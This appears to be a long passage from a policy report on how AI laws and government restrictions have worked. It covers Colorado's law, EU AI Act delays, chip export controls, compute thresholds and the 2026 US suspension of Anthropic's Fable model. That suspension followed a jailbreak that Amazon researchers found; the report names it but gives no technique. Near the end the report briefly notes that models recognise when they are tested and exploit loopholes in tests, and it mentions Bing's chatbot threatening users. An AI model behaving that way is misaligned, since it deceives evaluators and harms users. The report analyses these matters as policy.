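Thin evidence is a weaker objection to school AI bans than to a permanent law, because a district can quickly reverse a ban. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and dropped the policy that May, but the city did not find out what students had gained or lost in those four months. The new bans offer another chance to learn this. New York's ban stops at high school, and neighbouring districts have different rules, so researchers could compare similar students with and without access. Without such research, the districts may face the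 same decision in a few years knowing little more than they did in 2026.

### Colorado's law that never started

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions about people's lives, covering jobs, health care, education and housing, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI unlawfully treating people worse because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Organisations using the systems would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's likely effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but expressed "reservations".

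Technology companies also complained that the law would be expensive and would hold back innovation, StateScoop reported. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June in a special session in August 2025. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case. A magistrate judge then suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

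The court never had to decide whether Colorado could enforce the law, because Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 act as "never implemented".

Businesses and consumer groups still disagree about the narrower act. In October the state consulted on detailed rules for matters such as how a person must review an automated decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations, and complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost.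 Consumer groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

The 2024 act never applied, so it has no record of reducing or worsening discrimination. Some companies probably paid lawyers to prepare for it, and some may have tested their software for bias earlier than they otherwise would have, but nobody seems to have measured either effect. The delays spared businesses a law that even the governor doubted, but they also mean that by January 2027 people in Colorado will have waited more than two and a half years for any of the protection promised in 2024.

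### The European Union's postponement

The EU has put off similar duties. The AI Act classes software used in areas such as hiring, credit assessment and policing as "high-risk". Makers of this software must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, let people oversee the system, and have it assessed before they sell it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

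An amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the deadlines it postponed. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a broad pause on AI regulation, since other parts of the act still apply.

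The main argument for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed, because European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. The law requires some systems to allow human oversight, for example, but engineers need more detail to know what to build. Standards provide that detail, and a company that follows an approved one can be fairly confident of meeting the law. Without them, each company would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and wrong guesses would have hurt small companies most. The amendment was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules and reduce their burden on business, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes.

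More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider effort, which they saw as a rollback of people's rights. The delay means that people must wait longer for protection from faulty systems that refuse them jobs or loans. It may also let some systems avoid the duties permanently, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt until such a change. Most AI products change often, so this loophole may matter less than it seems.

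Postponing the duties was probably better than enforcing them when few companies knew how to meet them. But legislators chose the original date before anyone knew whether the standards would be ready, then changed it at the last moment. That put companies that had spent money to comply on time at a disadvantage to those that had waited, and both groups may now take the 2027 deadline less seriously.

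### Laws that changed what companies do

Illinois shows that a law on the use of AI can have a large effect. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or scans of people's faces. Users sued Facebook over software that recognised faces in photographs, and the company agreed to pay $650 million. In November 2021 it said it would shut down the system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. The following year Clearview AI, which had gathered billions of photographs from the internet, settled another case by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide.

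Facebook also mentioned wider public concerns, so the Illinois law may not have been its only reason. Still, the law was expensive to ignore because ordinary people could sue without proving that they had lost money, whereas job seekers cannot sue under New York City's Local Law 144. Allowing such lawsuits also made the Illinois law harsh on other businesses. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingers without proper consent, and in 2024 legislators limited how much each person could recover.

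Laws against sexual deepfakes, AI-made images showing real people naked or in sexual acts without their consent, have also changed what companies offer. In April 2024 the British government announced that it would make creating such images a crime, and two of the biggest deepfake sites soon blocked visitors from Britain. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" sites that August, and by June 2025 ten of the sites had closed or become inaccessible in California. In January 2026 users of xAI's chatbot Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, by a campaign group's estimate. After regulators in several countries intervened, xAI said it would block users from undressing real people in places where this was illegal.

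Legal pressure probably caused these changes, given their timing. It is much less clear whether fewer people became victims, because new sites are easy to open. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites that together had about 18.5 million visitors a month. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in early 2026, after the new restrictions, found that it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests.

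Newer laws go further, but nobody has yet measured their effects. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil-liberties groups fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures because that is quicker than checking a complaint. The EU's July amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

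California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest companies that build frontier AI to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks. The companies published the required documents. But 16 AI companies had already promised in 2024 to publish something similar, so the law mainly made such promises enforceable.

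The law got an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards required by its own published framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model. Because of SB 53, a company that departs from its own safety policy now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. This change is useful, but it is not evidence that models have become safer. Some evidence may come from the state's emergency office, which must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents starting in 2027.

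### Federal inaction

SB 53 and Colorado's law exist partly because Congress has passed no general law on AI. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures. Rules therefore differ from state to state, and some companies would prefer a single federal law.

Opponents of state rules have tried several ways to remove them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out. In December, supporters of the ban tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the plan depended on judges striking the laws down or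 states dropping them under pressure.

The Justice Department had never joined a case against a state's AI rules until it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado weakened the law three weeks later, which Ropes & Gray attribute to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor. But legislators had already postponed the law once to give themselves time to revise it, so they might well have weakened it without the lawsuit.

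The draft Great American AI Act proposed a compromise in which Congress would set national rules and override some state laws. Businesses would have one set of rules to follow, and people in states without AI laws would gain some protection. Critics feared that weak national rules would replace stronger state ones. Congress deadlocked, and by autumn 2026 it had passed neither national safety rules nor an override, which left SB 53 in force.

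It is hard to judge whether this inaction has done more good than harm. It has left states free to try different rules, and a company that sells nationwide may follow the strictest of them everywhere, as the Illinois settlements show. But it has also left people in many states with only older laws to rely on, and companies unsure which rules will survive. To assess overriding state laws, Congress would need to know how much companies would save and how much harm those laws would otherwise have prevented. Colorado's law provides no evidence of harm prevented, because the state replaced it before it took effect. Part of the federal government has acted, though, since the Commerce Department restricted two named frontier models in June 2026.

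### What this record shows about reliability

Nobody has weighed all the benefits of any of these laws against all its harms, so the results so far cannot show what share of AI policies leave people better off. As with older regulations, researchers also study what they have data on. Three papers examine a four-week ban in Italy because it was sudden and GitHub's data are public, but there is too little data to answer the far larger question of whether hiring software has become fairer.

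The record gives officials reason to doubt that an AI law will start on time and in the form legislators passed. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties were two of the most ambitious attempts to regulate the use of AI, and neither applied on its original date. An estimate of how likely a government is to carry out an AI policy well should include the chance that the policy never starts.

So far these laws have more often done too little than caused great damage. Even the highest credible estimate of the harm from Italy's ban is a 6.4% fall in some programmers' output for a month. This record is mildly reassuring about rules on use, but it is very weak evidence about the effects of a pause on frontier AI, which could do far more good or far more harm than an ignored audit rule.

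Better evidence could come soon. Colorado's replacement act and new California rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that they differ greatly in what they cover. Researchers could compare employers in the two states with similar employers elsewhere, but only if someone records how those employers treat applicants before the rules take effect.

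## What happens when governments restrict the most advanced AI?

No government has yet paused frontier AI development or set a general limit on its pace, so the nearest precedents are narrower restrictions. The United States has limited exports of AI chips since 2022. The EU and California impose extra obligations on models trained with very large amounts of computation. In June 2026, American officials held back three of the world's most capable models.

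### Export controls on chips

Frontier developers train their models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that very few companies can build. A government with power over some of these suppliers can restrict AI chips much more easily than the encryption software that the United States tried to control in the 1990s.

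On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China AI chips above a set performance level or equipment for making advanced chips. The rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. The administration wanted to slow AI only in China. A few weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

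The first rule restricted only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. A year later the department began restricting fast chips regardless of their connection speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H800's calculating speed but plenty of fast memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them.

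Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, saying it "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities as different as a stricter worldwide licence and controls aimed only at smuggling hotspots.

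The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department wrote this into a rule in January 2026, with case-by-case review and a cap on volume. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying some of the chips the US had decided to allow.

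Outsiders have only rough measures of what the controls achieved. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known large AI clusters and China had 15%. Their data covered perhaps a fifth of the world's capacity at most, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their clusters. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also obtained many chip components from TSMC through an intermediary. In June 2025 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

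People on both sides cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to the best American ones in January 2025. DeepSeek said the computing time to train its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. It trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, which the first rule had allowed, so its success is weak evidence about the stricter rule that followed. Its engineers found ways to work around the H800's slow connections, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

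Nvidia lost sales and took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 ban. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of China's market had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing caused part of that fall by discouraging purchases. But Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled, to $130 billion, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and China supplied 13% of it.

### Delay or spur?

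Huang and other critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market and led Chinese engineers to find ways to do more with less computing power. They assume that without the controls, China would have kept buying American chips and had less reason to make its own. Supporters assume that China would have bought as many Nvidia chips as it could and still subsidised its own industry, as it had done since at least 2014.

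Both sides can be right about what happened, as some invented figures show. Suppose that without controls, Chinese companies would have bought 2 million chips a year from Nvidia and 200,000 equally good ones from Huawei. With controls, they get 500,000 Nvidia chips, legally or not, and 600,000 from Huawei. Huawei then sells three times as many chips as it would have, but China has half the computing power it would have had. China could still end up stronger in the long run if Huawei kept growing faster than it would have without controls.

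The evidence that the controls have delayed Chinese developers is better so far, because those developers complain of a chip shortage and Huawei has not made it up. The evidence that scarcity made them more inventive is harder to interpret, because training has become cheaper everywhere and only gains beyond the usual trend could count as an effect of the controls. Nobody can yet tell whether Huawei will turn its protected market into a lasting advantage.

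The controls probably did little to slow AI worldwide. Nvidia could not meet demand for its chips for most of this period, so other customers could take much of the capacity that China did not get. A government that wanted a general slowdown would have to limit how many chips companies make or how anyone uses them.

### Compute thresholds

A developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on extra duties, though the threshold by itself forbids nothing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

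For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying three numbers:

1. the model's parameters, which are the values that training adjusts
2. the tokens, or pieces of text, that it learns from
3. six, because each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and four more to work out the adjustment

A regulator can check a reported number of operations against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, which costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

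European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in December 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4 slightly above it and nearly every other model below it. President Biden's order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶, above every model then known, so that it would apply to the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold. Neither threshold marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous.

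The EU's compute threshold can cover a weaker model while missing a stronger one. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

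A fixed threshold becomes less accurate every year. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation by a factor of 2.5 a year, as Cunningham and colleagues found for GPT-2, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below both thresholds. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a growing number of unremarkable models exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

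Distillation makes a training threshold easier to avoid. A developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the computation. The threshold also doesn't count the computation used when people run the model. The most powerful version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode in which it works harder on a task and delegates parts of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier model.

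Defenders of thresholds accept most of these points. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training computation only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test, and a threshold spares small companies that can't afford enough computation to reach it. The AI Act partly works this way. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself.

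This defence is convincing if someone competent examines the models the filter picks out and also watches for dangerous ones it misses. Otherwise, regulators end up using the threshold alone to decide which models are dangerous. Legislators did not set these thresholds to slow AI, and there is no good evidence that the thresholds have slowed it. The paperwork probably costs little compared with a training run at California's threshold, which would need about $140 million of computing time at the same prices.

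### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that identifies advanced AI models by their abilities instead of the amount of computation used to train them. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

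Under the order, officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The public might wait longer. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

A test of this kind would catch a dangerous model even if its developer had trained it cheaply. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. But a model can't be tested until its developer has built it, and the developer can't easily challenge a result based on classified questions.

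### How Anthropic's models went offline

Officials had worried about Anthropic's Mythos since April, when the company announced that the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 companies so that they could repair their own systems, then to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how trust then broke down. The government approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. By early June the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

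On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic itself said it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

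Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and that other models could do the same things.

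At about one o'clock that afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, the company's source said. Shortly after five the Commerce Department sent a letter forbidding Anthropic to give any foreign national access without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about ten.

When officials acted, they had Amazon's report and warnings from other companies, and the developer would not pause. They do not appear to have checked whether weaker models could do what Amazon had made Fable do. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

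Anthropic later tested other models itself, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones could find the same software flaws. Amazon had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do this too, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes a letter from other security experts making much the same point.

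Officials were worried about more than this one jailbreak. One told Axios that the government needed time to harden its own systems before models as capable as Mythos spread. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. It was reasonable to want a few weeks to prepare for that, but the order also took Mythos away from the companies using it to repair their software.

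### What the order prevented and cost

Nobody has published evidence that the order prevented an attack. If weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers had done, blocking Fable gave little protection against that technique. The order could have prevented harm if an attacker was about to find a more powerful jailbreak, but Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal one.

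The order did change Anthropic's behaviour. The company trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale scores four things:

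- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

With such a scale, officials on 12 June could have compared Amazon's finding with an agreed standard. Without an order, Anthropic might still have fixed the jailbreak, since Amazon had already reported it to the company, but Anthropic would probably have promised the government less.

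Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 to everyone on 1 July. Customers had gone without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Businesses had to "scramble for alternatives", according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026), but nobody seems to have estimated the cost. Anthropic said the new safeguard also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, a drawback that continued after the order ended. The order also worked against the administration's own programme to promote American AI to allies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

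The order's legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review explains that the letter restricted foreigners from every country, yet cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into Fable sees an answer, not the model's code or weights. The department could reply that foreign companies can distill the model by training copies on its answers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have provided a clearer category for exports of model weights, but the same administration had rescinded it a year earlier. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June.

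Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the market had returned to where it was before the government stepped in. The order delayed the use of one frontier model but did not restrict training of the next one. It may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because it also covered the company's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

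### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI, when two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

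OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, the day it had planned to release the model to everyone. Specialists at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The full release followed on 9 July. The request delayed the public release by 13 days, a delay that is unusually easy to measure because OpenAI had announced its original plan.

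This was more orderly than the process Anthropic went through. Officials had seen the model's abilities in advance, and customers didn't lose a tool they had already built into their work. The delay still had drawbacks. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including developers and businesses. The government has not published what CAISI found in those two weeks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testing made the release safer.

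### Licensing without published rules

Many critics concluded that the United States was now licensing frontier models without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had predicted this when the president signed the June order. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. When reporters wrote in July that OpenAI had been given approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", Axios reported.

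Both descriptions are partly accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, but two weeks earlier the company had seen its main competitor lose its best products in an evening. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which makes the fullest version of the criticism, treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. That probably overstates the controls' influence on OpenAI, which, according to Axios' source, had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

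Officials finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, but some leaked. According to Axios, during the government's 30 days companies would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, went to court for more information in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

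Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass published questions, but this doesn't explain why the government must also hide who makes the decision and on what grounds. Conner gives the example of officials quietly naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out. The administration's long feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, made the June order harder to trust. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that nobody could easily tell whether the order was motivated by safety or by hostility to the company.

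A Semafor writer offers a less sinister explanation: the government has little to hide because its methods for testing frontier models barely exist yet. That would make abuse less likely but mistakes more likely.

Most of these critics do not object to the power itself. Transformer says dangerous models probably need government oversight, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Others oppose the restrictions however officials write them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that America would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delays of two or three weeks are too short to test that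 claim. Companies that expect unpredictable reviews might invest less or release later, but it is too soon to measure this.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order against Anthropic had treated such use as an export.

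The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The exemption is partly practical, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Like the American chip controls, the draft would restrict who can obtain a country's technology, not how fast its own companies develop it.

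## Which policy designs limit the damage when officials are wrong?

Officials may have overreacted when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and next time they may miss something dangerous. They cannot rule out either error while experts disagree, but they can choose policy designs that make one of these errors do less harm.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it. In the food industry, an ingredient ban is an example of the first kind and a required nutrition label is an example of the second. Poor evidence can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. The paper lists 15 duties of the second kind for AI, such as registering frontier models, monitoring them after release, reporting incidents and documenting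 how to shut a system down. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added a few at state level.

These duties mainly guard against missing a danger. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, companies have done some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues were replying to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". They argued that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A clean safety record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.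 And industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose.

The two sides were much closer by July 2025, when Bommasani and 19 co-authors returned to the subject in *Science*. The article acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty, and it listed several authors' company ties. It recommended policies that produce evidence, including testing before release, more disclosure, and monitoring of harms afterwards. It also asked for legal protection for outside researchers, because many companies' terms of service forbid jailbreaking, which researchers must do to measure how easily criminals could misuse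 a model.

The remaining dispute is about dangers such as loss of control, for which there is only partial evidence. The *Science* article treats experts' disagreement about these dangers as a reason to gather more evidence. Casper and colleagues worry that proof may never come in time. Both positions are reasonable, and both make gathering more evidence the first step.

Policymakers may be able to learn from aviation how to get honest reports. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty. AI companies have an incentive to discourage written warnings, because a warning from an engineer can lose them a lawsuit, and lawyers advise them accordingly. Casper and colleagues would make documentation compulsory and let courts compare a company's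 records with its rivals'. Companies would then take a greater risk by ignoring a written warning, but they would also have more reason to discourage engineers from writing frank ones. A law could reduce this conflict by setting much higher penalties for companies that hide incidents than for those that report them.

Evidence rules fail when nobody acts on the evidence. New York City's hiring law produced audits, but the city hardly looked at them.

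### Duties triggered by what a model can do

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Under a capability trigger, a developer must add a stated safeguard, or stop, once tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing. This avoids restricting today's models for what later ones might do, while leaving a plan in place for the later ones. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many of these frameworks include triggers.

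Some triggers have changed what companies do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies had decided in advance to treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold. Nobody knows whether this prevented an attack.

Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research shows what happens without such an answer. By early 2026, the company's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy, so its judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version of the same report, it called a factor above two plausible,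 according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). After reading the confidential version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 than between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports these figures:

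| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Most of the METR team's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The estimates cover only well-specified tasks with easily graded results. The headline finding in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, omits this limit. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone had raised the speed by a factor of about 1.8, which may or may not meet a trigger set at a factor of two, depending on how the company words it.

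When a threshold falls in the middle of such a wide range, a company can sincerely report a result on either side of it. The definition of the trigger should therefore specify who measures and what happens when the range includes the threshold. Better tests would help, but models can often recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests.

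### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators in every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators could watch a model during training and question the staff who build it, so the public would depend less on what a company says about itself. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment.

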